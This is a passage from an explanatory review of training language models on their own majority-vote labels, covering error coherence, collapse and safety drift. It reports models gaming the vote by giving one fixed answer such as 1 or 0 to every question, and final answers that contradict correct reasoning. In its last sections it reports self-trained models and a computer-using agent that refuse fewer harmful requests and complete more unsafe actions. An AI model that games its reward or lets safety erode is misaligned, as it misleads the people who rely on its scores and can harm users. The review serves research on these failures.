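If the shrinkage β is 0.2, the model moves 80 percent as far in the gold direction, much as it would with a lower learning rate. Misdirection is the length of the sideways part divided by the length of the gold update, R⊥ = ‖E⊥‖ / ‖G_gold‖. Without shrinkage, a misdirection of 0.22 turns the update about 12 degrees away from the gold direction.

The sideways part is a sum of errors from many questions. A hundred errors of equal length add up to an error 100 times as long if they all point the same way, but only about 10 times as long if their directions are unrelated. Error coherence, ρ_e, measures how much wrong labels on different questions push the parameters in a common direction. It is the average alignment between the errors of two questions, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. ρ_g is the same measure for gold gradients.

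Proposition 2 of the paper combines these quantities. If a share ε of the B questions in a batch have wrong labels, then

R⊥² = ε · (s_e² / s_g²) · [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g],

where s_e and s_g are the typical lengths of one question's sideways error and one question's gold gradient. When ρ_e is zero, the numerator in the last factor stays at 1 while the denominator grows with the batch. Misdirection then shrinks towards zero at any error rate. When ρ_e is positive, the numerator grows too, and misdirection settles at ε · (s_e/s_g) · √(ρ_e/ρ_g) however large the batch becomes.

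Suppose 30 percent of the labels are wrong, errors and gold gradients have equal lengths, and gold coherence is 0.02. With 256 questions, the denominator is 1 + 255 × 0.02, or 6.1, so incoherent errors give a misdirection of √(0.3/6.1), or about 0.22. The table compares this with the misdirection from errors that are as coherent as the gold gradients.

| Error coherence | Misdirection, 256 questions | Misdirection, 2,560 questions | Limit for very large batches |
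|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.30 |

A batch ten times as large removes almost two thirds of the misdirection in the first row and about an eighth in the second.

### Comparing the directions of updates

Wilson and colleagues compared updates on five models, using mathematics problems, to find out which row describes real votes. The cosine of the angle between two updates is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A raw cosine is hard to interpret because most of a question's gradient is specific to that question. Even two gold updates from different questions had a cosine of only 0.37 to 0.84.

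The team therefore corrected for this sampling noise. They split the questions at random into two halves and calculated three cosines across the halves: X between a vote update and a gold update, Y between two gold updates, and Z between two vote updates. The corrected cosine is

c∞ = X / √(Y · Z).

The corrected cosine estimates what the cosine between the vote and gold updates would be if each update came from an unlimited number of questions. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, X was only 0.360, but Y was 0.371 and Z was 0.352, so the corrected value is very close to 1. Sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1.

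| Model | Gold with gold (Y) | Vote with gold (X) | Corrected cosine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988–1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965–1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968–1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921–1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940–1.073) |

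Every interval includes 1, although the intervals for the Llama models are wide enough to allow an angle of 20 degrees. The vote errors also look incoherent. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the average alignment between gold gradients was 0.022 for questions with a correct majority and 0.007 for questions with a wrong one. The average alignment between vote errors was below 0.0005 in both groups, about the same as for a random reward.

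The test may make the majority vote look better than it is. About a third of the first responses from Qwen3-4B-Base had no readable final answer, and neither method rewards such responses. Both updates therefore push the model towards readable answers whether or not the labels are right, which could account for part of the agreement between them.

The comparison also leaves out questions on which every response earned the same gold reward, since these have no gold gradient. For Qwen3-4B-Base this removed 92 of 256 questions, and judging by the paper's counts, the model seems to have got all 16 responses wrong on them. Votes still produce updates on such questions. When Wilson and colleagues put them back, the corrected cosine barely changed, at 0.985, but misdirection within the batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75. On questions the model can rarely answer, errors may need a much larger batch to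 average out.

### Random errors and errors that follow a rule

Suppose a program flips each gold reward (1 to 0 or 0 to 1) independently with probability ε. The average update is then exactly (1 − 2ε) times the gold update, so at ε = 0.2 it points in the same direction and is 60 percent as long. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, reports the same factor in several other analyses, in the more general form of 1 minus the rate of accepting wrong answers minus the rate of rejecting right ones.

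Wilson and colleagues compared flipping rewards at random with flipping them by a rule that took the reward away from the longest correct responses and gave one to the shortest incorrect responses. They applied these and several other rewards to the same responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

| Reward | Responses with the wrong reward | Error coherence | Corrected cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.0003 | 0.997 |
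| Random flips | 20.4% | 0.0012 | 1.011 |
| Flips by the length rule | 9.7% | 0.048 | 0.773 |
| Flips by the length rule | 20.4% | 0.043 | 0.287 |
| Flips by the length rule | 31.4% | 0.042 | −0.129 |
| Vote weighted by self-certainty | 23.3% | 0.0016 | 0.975 |
| Self-certainty, adjusted for length | – | 0.042 | 0.969 |
| Separate reward model | – | 0.054 | 0.982 |

At a 20 percent error rate, random flips left the update's direction intact, but errors that followed the length rule almost destroyed it. At 31 percent, the update pointed slightly away from the gold direction. A sideways push can't cause that reversal by itself, so the shrinkage must have exceeded 1, meaning the errors cancelled the whole gold component and pushed the model in the opposite direction.

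Whether votes can replace gold labels depends on the size and common direction of their errors, not only on error coherence, as the paper concludes. The reward model's errors were the most coherent in the table, yet its corrected cosine was 0.982. The vote weighted by self-certainty had a slightly lower corrected cosine, even though its errors were almost as incoherent as random flips. Shared errors do little harm if they point roughly along the gold update, but a lot if they point against it.

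Training runs with a faulty answer checker support this reading. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimal numbers. Moderate random errors by the checker mostly delayed learning. When the checker accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", the models mostly kept reasoning correctly but stopped improving early. When it accepted any response containing "python", accuracy fell to nearly zero because the models learned to write code-like text and invent its output.

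Their checker could also accept answers that were close to correct. Accepting near misses only above the correct number, or only below it, did more damage than accepting them on both sides, especially for OLMo3-7B, even though the one-sided checker made fewer mistakes at the start. It probably pushed the model to overestimate, or underestimate, on every question. A model can learn to trigger this kind of fault, which makes it more dangerous than an error set in advance.

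### What happened over a training run

A single update can point in the right direction even if the whole run doesn't end in the right place. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 26 steps, once with majority votes as labels and once with gold labels. Both runs used the same 256 questions at each step, with 16 responses per question. At step 20 of the vote run, the update contained 98 percent of the gold component and pointed 14 degrees away from it.

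This run also provides the clearest evidence that training on some questions can correct wrong majorities on others. The team tested the model on the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems, almost none of which appeared in the training data. The starting model had a wrong majority on 66 of them. By step 20, 13 of the 66 (20 percent) had a correct majority, while resampling the same model's answers changed only 7 percent from wrong to right. Of the 68 problems that began with a correct majority, 3 lost it.

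Gold labels still produced the better model. On all of MATH-500, maj@64 rose from 0.747 to 0.772 in the vote run and to 0.845 in the gold run. Pass@1 rose by 0.237 in the vote run and 0.262 in the gold run. The vote run therefore achieved about 90 percent of the gold run's gain in single-answer accuracy but only about a quarter of its gain in majority-vote accuracy. Doubling the vote run's batch to 512 questions did not close the gap, so random error within each step is unlikely to be the cause.

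The errors may instead build up from step to step. Between steps 3 and 11, the errors of two different steps had an average cosine of 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for gold gradients. In a random walk with independent steps, distance grows roughly as the number of steps to the power 0.5. The accumulated error grew with a power of 0.594. When the team randomised the sign of each step's error, which removes any common direction, the power was 0.540.

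The excess is small, but it could matter in longer runs. If the alignment stayed at 0.030, the common part of the error would outweigh the random part after about 33 steps, by the same arithmetic as for batches. The run stopped after 26. The 33-step estimate is extrapolated from nine steps, and nobody has measured whether the alignment stays constant.

These training runs used only Qwen3-4B-Base, and Qwen models are known to improve even under rewards unrelated to correctness. Entropy in the vote run also rose sharply after step 15, which Wilson and colleagues did not analyse. They computed cosines between raw gradients, but the optimiser used in training rescales each parameter's update, which could change the angle.

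### What each account explains

Repetition explains much of the disagreement between the two accounts. Wilson and colleagues drew 6,656 questions from a pool of 29,000, so they did not need to repeat any. Test-time training uses the same questions many times. Each repeat of a question the model gets wrong pushes it towards the same wrong answer, while the pushes from other questions vary. A model can therefore become fixed on a wrong answer to a repeated question and still improve on questions it has never seen.

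The single-question account fits the modest gain in majority accuracy, because sharpening mainly turns existing majority answers into reliable single answers. The batch account is needed to explain the 13 majorities that changed from wrong to right, and why training on votes closely matched training on gold labels early on. Repetition alone does not explain collapse. When He and colleagues varied the number of DAPO problems but kept 600 updates, Qwen3-1.7B-Base stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems, even though smaller sets meant more repetition, and collapsed with 512 or more.

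Wrong labels also harm some models more than others. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced some gold labels with the model's own most frequent wrong answer, which is the label a wrong vote would supply. With up to 30 percent wrong labels, most models did nearly as well as with clean ones. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70 percent wrong labels. Llama models in those subjects, and Qwen models on graph puzzles, got worse at 50 percent.

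When votes completely replaced gold labels, only Qwen models specialised in mathematics improved. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained nothing from majority-vote training on mathematics, although Wilson and colleagues had measured a corrected cosine of 0.997 for the same model at the start. Near-perfect agreement on the first update evidently does not guarantee that training will succeed.

A higher error rate also lowers accuracy even if the errors cancel perfectly, because each wrong label replaces a correct one, and only correct labels carry information about which answers are right. In Zhu and Kang's experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the loss of accuracy grew steadily from 1.5 percent with a tenth of the labels wrong to 9.8 percent with all of them wrong.

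### Errors shared by many questions

Wilson and colleagues infer that gold labels should have the greatest advantage where the same mistake recurs across many questions, as with common misconceptions. They did not test this, and their evidence comes from mathematics, where wrong majorities appear to be specific to each problem.

The counting question from the first section shows how a recurring mistake could arise. Suppose a model regularly forgets to subtract the overlap between two groups. Few questions in a mixed batch would involve this mistake, but in a batch devoted to such problems, the vote would reward it repeatedly. If 10 percent of the labels are wrong and their error coherence is 0.2, with the other assumptions as before, misdirection is 0.31 at 256 questions and 0.32 at 2,560, so a larger batch does not help. The earlier example reached the same level in a large batch with 30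 percent wrong labels. Narrow training sets would therefore carry more risk than varied ones with the same error rate.

A preference for a certain kind of response could have a similar effect, because it can appear on every question. The closest measured cases are the rewards in the table that favour confident answers or a reward model's preferences, which turned the update by 11 to 14 degrees. A deviation of that size matters little in one step but could add up if it pointed the same way throughout a long run. None of these experiments tracked a shared misconception or preference through majority-vote training, so both predictions are inferred from the formula and from single updates.

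A developer without gold labels also can't check directly whether errors are coherent, because the error is defined as the difference from the gold update. The developer could estimate this from a sample of labelled questions in the same field, but the estimate would miss any misconception that the model shares with the people who wrote the answer key.

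## How agreement can be gained without being right

The wrong majorities described so far came from a model that worked on a question and made the same mistake in most of its responses. Agreement can also rise when the model doesn't work on the question at all. A model that answers 1 to everything always agrees with itself, so it earns the full majority-vote reward. Two research groups have trained models that ended up doing almost exactly this.

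### What counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving, or while damaging, what the reward is meant to represent. Under a majority vote, the reward is the average share of responses that match the most common answer, and developers use it as a proxy for accuracy. The clearest sign of hacking is therefore that agreement rises while accuracy falls.

A model can game a majority vote without any internal representation of the vote or plan to exploit it. Each update makes rewarded responses more likely, regardless of why they agreed, and enough updates can lead to an empty answer.

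Read literally, the definition also covers a majority that is wrong by genuine mistake, because training on its answer raises agreement and lowers accuracy. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* describes this case as a confidently wrong model reinforcing its own mistakes. It attributes the problem to noisy rewards, to rewards that depend too closely on the model's own predictions, and to an imbalance in which wrong answers receive too much reward and correct ones too little. But the wrong answer in this case still depends on the question. In the counting example, the model reached 27 by ignoring the overlap. If the question said 200 instead of 100, the same mistake would give 55, whereas a model that has learned to always answer 1 would still answer 1. From here on, "reward hacking" refers only to the second failure, in which agreement no longer depends on the question.

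Overfitting is a separate problem from vote hacking, and it can happen even with perfect labels. Rahman and colleagues trained several small models on just eight mathematics problems with gold labels. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct came within 1 percent of its highest training reward after 55 steps, by which time it had gained 10.8 points on MATH-500. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps and gained 29.7 points. They conclude that the Llama model quickly memorised its training examples, with reasoning that did not justify its answers. Those answers were still correct, whereas a model that has hacked a vote gets even its training questions wrong.

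The phrase "model collapse" can also mislead. He et al. use it for failures of reinforcement learning, but in earlier work on generative models it describes what happens when developers train each new model to imitate the output of the last. Rare outputs go missing from the samples, so the next model isn't trained on them, and variety shrinks with each generation, even without a reward. Shafayat et al. consider it an open question how far these findings apply to reinforcement learning.

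### Many ways to earn the maximum

The average reward on a question reaches 1 only when all the responses agree. A model that always follows a rule that assigns one final answer to each question gives matching responses, so it earns an average reward of 1 on every question, even if the answers are wrong.

The table compares four kinds of behaviour on an imaginary set of questions. On each question, half of the starting model's responses match its majority answer. That answer is correct on 60 percent of the questions, and on the others one response in eight is correct.

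| Behaviour | Average reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.5 | 35% |
| Always gives the starting majority answer | 1 | 60% |
| Always gives the correct answer | 1 | 100% |
| Answers 1 to every question | 1 | The share of questions whose answer is 1 |

Shafayat and colleagues describe the fixed answer as the optimal policy under their training objective. More exactly, it is one of a great many optima that all get the same score from the vote. Which one a model reaches depends on where it starts and how easily training can get there. The fixed answer is relatively easy to reach because a single change in the model's behaviour produces agreement on every question.

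A KL penalty favours some of these optima over others, but only slightly. Suppose the starting model gives the majority answer to a question in 40 percent of its responses and answers 1 in 1 percent. Always giving the majority answer requires a divergence of at least ln(1/0.40), or 0.92, and always answering 1 requires at least ln(1/0.01), or 4.6. At β = 0.005, a penalty strength that He and colleagues tried, the penalty is only 0.018 larger for the useless answer of 1, while moving from 40 percent agreement to unanimity adds 0.6 to the reward.

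### Why the vote offers no way back

Suppose a model answers 1 to every question. If the program samples 32 responses to a question, they all agree, so every advantage is zero, as in the eight-answer example once the vote became unanimous. The same happens on every other question in the batch, so the vote contributes nothing to the update. Programs that divide the advantages by their standard deviation add a small constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, so the result is still zero.

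Suppose one of the 32 responses gives the correct answer and the other 31 agree on a wrong one. The correct response receives a reward of 0 while the average is 31/32, so its advantage is about −0.97, and the update makes it less likely. The correct answer earns a reward only if it wins the vote. If the model gives it 1 percent of the time, its chance of winning among 32 responses is far below one in a billion billion.

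Factors other than the vote could still change the model. Shafayat and colleagues subtract their KL penalty from the reward, so responses that tie in the vote can still have slightly different advantages. These differences favour text that the starting model would have produced. Labelled questions in the batch could have a much stronger effect.

### The collapse on the DAPO problems

Shafayat and colleagues saw this happen when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the DAPO problems. Its accuracy on competition problems outside the training set peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, then dropped suddenly. At the same time, the self-assigned reward and the KL divergence jumped. A run with gold labels kept improving.

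After 1,200 steps, the model answered every prompt with a boxed 1 and a few unrelated words or symbols. One prompt asked how many perfect squares below 2,023 are divisible by 5. The model had started a sensible derivation before training, but afterwards it replied with the word "espionage", a dash and a boxed 1.

Repetition of the training questions cannot explain this decline. At 16 questions per update, 600 steps use 9,600 of the 17,398 problems, so the decline began before the model had finished its first pass through the data. The jump in KL divergence fits the calculation above, in which always answering 1 moves the model about five times as far from its starting point as always giving its majority answer. The stray words also fit the reward, because the program reads only the final answer and the vote therefore does not penalize incoherence in the rest of the response.

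When Shafayat and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, it also collapsed on DAPO. It remained stable on MATH-12K, an easier set, and gave mixed results on past AIME problems.

*Co-rewarding* (2025), which proposes a more stable form of self-rewarded training, found similar behaviour on about 14,000 DAPO problems. Under majority voting, the rewards of Qwen3-4B-Base, Qwen3-8B-Base and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose quickly and peaked early. Accuracy rose briefly and then fell to zero.

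An early peak in reward is not enough to show reward hacking, though the paper treats it as a clear sign. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on only the easiest third of DAPO, the reward also rose close to 1 very quickly and then settled around 0.9, yet accuracy held up for three passes through the data. The collapsed run differed in that accuracy fell and the model gave the same answer to unrelated questions.

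### How a useless answer can win votes

In the convergence proof by He and colleagues, the model ends up giving its original majority answers, so the sharpening theory does not predict that it will give the same answer to every question. For that to happen with the answer 1, it must become the majority answer on questions where other answers used to be.

Majority voting can reinforce a nearly arbitrary answer to a hard question more strongly than a well-supported answer to an easy one. Suppose two of eight responses to a hard question end in 1, and the other six each end in a different number. The answer 1 wins with two votes, and the average reward is 0.25. Each winning response has an advantage of +0.75, for a total of +1.5. On an easy question where seven of eight responses agree, each winning response has an advantage of +0.125, for a total of +0.875.

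These pushes can reinforce each other across questions, because small numbers such as 0 and 1 are plausible answers to many of them. When one of these numbers wins a vote, shared parameters can make it more likely on other questions, where it may then win more votes. The errors then become coherent, in the sense of the previous section, whereas pushes towards unrelated answers would partly cancel.

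Early in training, easier questions with correct majorities can outweigh this effect. As the model becomes unanimous on those questions, their advantages shrink towards zero and the hard questions supply most of the update. This would explain why accuracy first rises and then drops suddenly, and why Shafayat and colleagues saw earlier collapse on DAPO than on MATH-12K. They suggest that harder problems make it easier for training to replace a model's existing knowledge with consistent answers. The account here is more specific, but it is an inference from the arithmetic of the vote. Confirming it would require a record of which answers won each vote in the steps before a collapse.

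### Correct reasoning followed by zero

A collapsed model can still produce coherent reasoning. Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B without gold labels. At step 846, each response they examined reasoned correctly towards the answer but then gave 0 as the final answer.

This model could evidently still solve the problems, but because of training, its final answers no longer followed from its reasoning. There was little wrong with the reasoning, and the final answers agreed perfectly, so checking either alone would miss the failure. Comparing each final answer with the reasoning before it reveals the failure.

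Rahman and colleagues define reasoning faithfulness as how well a model's intermediate steps logically support its final answer. They found that faithfulness before reinforcement learning predicted which models would improve on new questions under weak supervision, meaning very few labels, wrong labels, or rewards computed by the model. The variety of a model's outputs did not predict this. The Llama models produced more varied responses than the Qwen models throughout training but generalised less well.

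Results also depended on the subject. Qwen models did best in mathematics and science, which were well represented in their pretraining data. Llama models in all the subjects tested, and Qwen models on graph puzzles, reached high training rewards quickly but learned little that transferred. When Rahman and colleagues gave a Llama model further pretraining on mathematics, its behaviour in reinforcement learning came to resemble Qwen's, which suggests that the difference came from pretraining rather than the model family. Qwen models can still fail on mathematics, as the general-purpose Qwen that learned to answer 0 did.

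### Five rewards and how they fail

He and colleagues compared five intrinsic rewards by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO. One reward was based on the majority vote, and the others favored self-certainty, low token-level entropy, a high average log-probability per token, and a high probability for the whole response. Accuracy rose and later fell under all five, though majority voting and self-certainty performed best. Accuracy decayed gradually in some runs, while in others the responses became very short or the model repeated itself.

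A confidence reward can shorten responses because a response's probability falls with each added token. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a response of 10 tokens has a probability of 0.35, and one of 100 tokens about 0.00003. Leaving out the reasoning therefore raises the reward greatly, even if the model is no more confident in its answer.

Averaging over tokens removes that incentive but creates an incentive to repeat text. Once a model has repeated a phrase a few times, it can predict the next repetition almost perfectly. Suppose 200 tokens of reasoning have an average entropy of 0.5, and the model adds 800 tokens of repetition with an average entropy of 0.01. The overall average falls from 0.5 to about 0.11, so a reward for low average entropy is higher for the padded response even though the reasoning is the same.

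Majority voting creates neither of these incentives because it depends only on the final answer. This may be why it lasted longer than most of the others. Tuning the training settings also delayed the decline, but training still collapsed near 1,000 steps with the most stable setting.

Accuracy can also collapse without reward hacking. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* describes training Qwen-2.5-3B and Qwen-2.5-7B on competitive-programming tasks. A grading program, not the model, decided whether each solution passed. The share of single attempts that passed peaked within tens of steps and then fell, sometimes almost to zero. The paper rules out forgetting one task while learning another, and attributes the decline to excessive optimisation on the same task.

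In those runs, the quantity that training was meant to raise eventually fell, whereas in the DAPO collapse, the self-assigned reward jumped while accuracy fell. A loss of accuracy alone doesn't show which failure occurred, so some of the gradual declines under intrinsic rewards may partly reflect unstable training. The models that answered 1 or 0 to everything are much clearer cases of gaming the vote, since their answers match what it rewards.

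### Why small question sets escape

The Qwen3-1.7B-Base runs by He and colleagues, described in the previous section, collapsed when trained on 512 or more DAPO problems but not on 128 or fewer. Shafayat and colleagues also found no collapse when they trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. By the end of training, their model gave the same answer on every attempt at nearly every problem, which the majority vote rewards. It still gave different answers to different problems, and its accuracy remained high.

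Their explanation is that the model soon settles on an answer to each question in a small set, so the advantages disappear and training stops changing it. A large set keeps supplying questions on which the responses still differ. The winning answer's score rises in proportion to f(1 − f), where f is its share of the votes, so a new question with f = 0.40 pushes the model about twelve times as hard as an old one with f = 0.98. On a large set, a general habit that produces agreement on unfamiliar questions earns more reward than memorising a separate answer to each familiar one.

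The number of questions is not the only factor, however. Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-14B-Base both remained stable on the easiest third of DAPO, which contains about 5,800 problems, far more than the 512 on which Qwen3-1.7B-Base collapsed. The models differ, so the results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that the amount of disagreement the questions produce matters more than the number of questions. Even thousands of easy questions produce little disagreement.

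A small set also doesn't protect against wrong answers. It can stop training before the model gives the same answer to every question, but the model may still have learned a different wrong answer to each one. Accuracy on AIME 2024 remained high because enough of the majority answers were correct.

### When the model also writes the questions

In a system that writes its own problems, the reward for writing them can also go wrong. R-Zero's proposer gets the highest reward when the solver's confidence is near 50 percent, but a badly written question can split the solver's votes as well as a difficult one can.

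Given the problem "Find a number whose square is 9," the solver might answer 3 half the time and −3 the other half. This even split earns the proposer the maximum reward, although the problem is easy and both answers are correct. The vote then makes one answer the label, and training pushes the solver away from the other. A question that omits necessary information or contradicts itself could split the vote in the same way. A penalty for repetition limits such questions but doesn't rule them out, because the proposer can vary their subject and wording.

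Even well-written problems have unreliable labels when the leading answer receives only half the votes. If the solver's agreement matched its accuracy exactly, half of those labels would be wrong. Further rounds should make this worse. Sharpening raises agreement on right and wrong answers alike, so votes that were once split become nearly unanimous, and the proposer must find harder or more confusing problems to bring agreement back to 50 percent. Pseudo-label accuracy would then tend to fall from round to round, even while the solver improved on problems of fixed difficulty.

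In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues argue that researchers have mostly treated instability in such systems as a problem of reward design. In their view, stability depends separately on the reward and on a gate that decides which generated tasks enter the training pool. The square-root problem illustrates why a gate is needed, because a solver reward that accepts only one answer will penalise correct responses as long as the problem stays in the pool.

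A student project at Stanford suggests that the proposer can fail even when the solver's answers are checkable. In *Learnable Curricula via Self-Play for Verifiable Reasoning Tasks*, Wen trained a solver together with a curriculum that favoured problems with high information gain, those from which the solver should learn most. The curriculum collapsed unless Wen added strong pressure for diversity. With that pressure and some curated problems mixed in, training on self-generated problems matched the earlier result on the original dataset. The evidence is limited, but wrong majority votes are an unlikely cause of the collapse because the tasks had verifiable answers.

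### Is collapse inevitable?

He et al. report that all intrinsic methods eventually collapse, though at different times. The other experiments with plain majority voting on large sets of hard problems mostly support this. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen3-14B-Base and Qwen3-1.7B-Base all collapsed on DAPO. A run may look stable only because it ended too soon. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base, using eight or fewer rollouts kept accuracy stable for a full pass through DAPO, but even the most stable setting failed later.

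They also claim that the timing depends on the model's prior, meaning how well its initial confidence matches correctness, rather than on engineering choices, but their own results show that the settings clearly matter too. With 32 rollouts, accuracy collapsed within 180 steps, compared with about 1,000 in the most stable setting. The prior may still explain why some models last longer than others under the same settings.

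Collapse is not mathematically inevitable. A model that settles on its original majority answers also earns the maximum reward, and the vote stops updating it, so it keeps the accuracy of those answers. Training on small question sets appears to end this way. On a large set, the outcome depends on whether the model becomes unanimous on enough questions before an empty answer starts to spread.

Reports of stable training on larger sets usually involve easier questions or a different reward. Shafayat and colleagues say that the model trained on easy DAPO problems could still collapse with further training. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* reports greater stability when an ensemble of models supplies the rewards. *Co-rewarding* reports more reliable gains from its own method than from ordinary self-rewarding, but it also reports that the ordinary methods performed worse only occasionally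 on the MATH and OpenRS training sets, so even plain voting often avoids collapse in a run of ordinary length.

Fixing the labels before training removes the incentive to give the same answer to every question, because answering 1 then earns a reward only where the stored label is 1. Shafayat and colleagues found that this made training much more stable, with performance comparable to ordinary self-training. But as described earlier, when He and colleagues reused the rewards from the first vote, accuracy on three competition sets fell to zero. Training on a model's own labels can therefore destroy accuracy in ways other than teaching the model to repeat one answer.

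The claim also depends on which rewards count as intrinsic. He et al. found that performance kept improving under training with self-verification, without the usual decline. They class self-verification as an external method, so the result does not contradict their claim. Under the definition used here, the reward is intrinsic, so the experiment is a counterexample, though only for the length of the run.

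## Drift in behaviour that the reward does not measure

A model can avoid collapse and keep improving at mathematics while getting worse in ways that mathematics scores don't measure. The same parameters produce its answers to competition problems, its advice, its code and its refusals of harmful requests. Training on one kind of prompt therefore slightly changes its responses to others, and a vote on mathematics answers doesn't measure those changes.

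### Two updates with the same reward

Suppose a model refuses 95 percent of harmful requests, and training could make either of two updates. Both raise average agreement on the mathematics questions from 0.50 to 0.52. Update A does not change the refusal rate, while update B lowers it by 0.1 percentage points. Both updates get the same score from the vote, so the reward does not discourage update B.

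A small parameter change Δθ changes the average reward by about Δθ · ∇J and the refusal rate by about Δθ · ∇R, where ∇J and ∇R are the gradients of the average reward and the refusal rate. A model has billions of parameters, so many updates have the same effect on the reward but different effects on refusals.

A drop of 0.1 percentage points in the refusal rate is too small to notice, but 200 such drops would lower it from 95 to 75 percent. If each update were equally likely to raise or lower the rate by 0.1 points, the typical net change after 200 updates would be only about 1.4 points. The total change depends on whether the side effects of different updates are in the same direction, much as error coherence determines whether wrong labels add up.

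A KL penalty does little to help, because trainers normally compute it on responses to the training questions. If those are all mathematics problems, the penalty doesn't directly measure changes in refusals. Gold labels don't help either, because an answer key for mathematics would also score the two updates equally.

### What counts as drift

Drift is a cumulative change in behaviour, away from what the developers intended, that the training reward neither encourages nor measures. It differs from reward hacking, which raises the reward. The model that learned to answer 1 to every question increased its reward that way, whereas update B weakens refusals with no gain in reward.

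Forgetting is the loss of an ability, such as translating French. Drift can involve forgetting, but a model can also drift by acquiring a new habit, or by complying with requests that it still recognises as harmful. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, which classifies risks from self-improving systems. They point out that a model can lose capabilities, or collapse, without violating any safety constraint, so researchers have to test safety separately.

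Whether a change counts as drift also depends on what the developers wanted. If a model used to refuse harmless medical questions and now answers them, its refusal rate has fallen and its behaviour has probably improved. A falling refusal rate is evidence of drift only on requests that the model was supposed to refuse.

### Fewer refusals after self-training

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed measurements in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They tested several published systems before and after self-training. They use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that leads to unintended and harmful behaviour.

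Four of the models came from Absolute Zero, which writes its own programming tasks and bases rewards on running code rather than on majority votes. The tests were HarmBench (400 harmful requests), HEx-PHI (300), SALAD-Bench (about 21,000) and, for the two coding models, RedCode-Gen (160 requests for malicious software). The table gives the percentage of safe responses, or of refusals for RedCode-Gen, before and after self-training.

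| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

All 14 figures fell. Some of the declines, such as the first (18 requests out of 400), are small enough that they could individually be due to chance. But the SALAD-Bench declines are based on thousands of requests, and chance is a poor explanation for 14 changes in the same direction.

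A response can count as safe without being a refusal. On HEx-PHI, for example, a language model grades each response from 1 to 5, and every grade below 5 counts as safe, even when the response partly helps with a harmful request. Part of the decline on such tests could therefore come from the models getting better at following all instructions, including harmful ones. This matters most for the two general Qwen models, which were base models without the usual training to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones.

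RedCode-Gen is stricter because only a clear refusal counts. The 7-billion-parameter coding model refused about 50 of the 160 requests before self-training and 1 afterwards. The largest decline may have occurred on this test because its requests resemble the training tasks, which also ask for a program, and Absolute Zero rewards the model for producing working code but never for refusing to write any.

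Meanwhile, the same coding model improved on the scores a developer would normally watch, rising from 54.0 to 72.6 percent on MATH-500 and from 19.9 to 31.7 percent on LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

To see when the decline happens, Shao and colleagues ran Absolute Zero's training for 200 steps on Qwen2.5-7B and its coding version, and measured HarmBench safety every ten steps. Safety fell gradually, without a sudden break like the one in the DAPO collapse. They conclude that each step of self-improvement contributes to the decline, but a smoothed curve cannot establish the effect of every step.

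They also looked for harmful material in the tasks and solutions that the 7-billion-parameter coding model had generated, and found none. The labels were correct too, so removing harmful data or fixing wrong votes would not have prevented the decline in safety.

Further training on 1,000 pairs of responses that contrast safe with unsafe behaviour partly repaired the self-trained Qwen2.5-7B. Its HarmBench score rose from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below the original model's 64.0 percent.

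### The web agent and the phishing sites

Shao and colleagues also tested SEAgent, a 7-billion-parameter model that operates a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. During self-training, a separate program gives it increasingly difficult practice tasks. The safety test used 140 cases in ten categories from a benchmark called RiOSWorld. Some cases contained a harmful instruction from the user, and others a hazard on the screen.

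After self-training, the share of cases in which the agent completed an unsafe action rose from 39.5 to 55.3 percent overall, and from 18.2 to 71.4 percent on phishing websites. In one case, a user asked the agent to insert a horrific picture into an ordinary video to startle viewers on social media. The original agent refused, but the self-trained one edited the video.

The phishing result is harder to interpret. Shao and colleagues say the original agent avoided clicking on phishing sites and self-training destroyed this awareness. But in the example they print, the original agent shows no suspicion. It takes the page for a real chatbot site, clicks on the text box, waits and gives up. The self-trained agent gets further and clicks a button that leads to a malicious page. The analysis printed beside the example fits this behaviour, describing an agent that became more capable but no more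 aware of risk.

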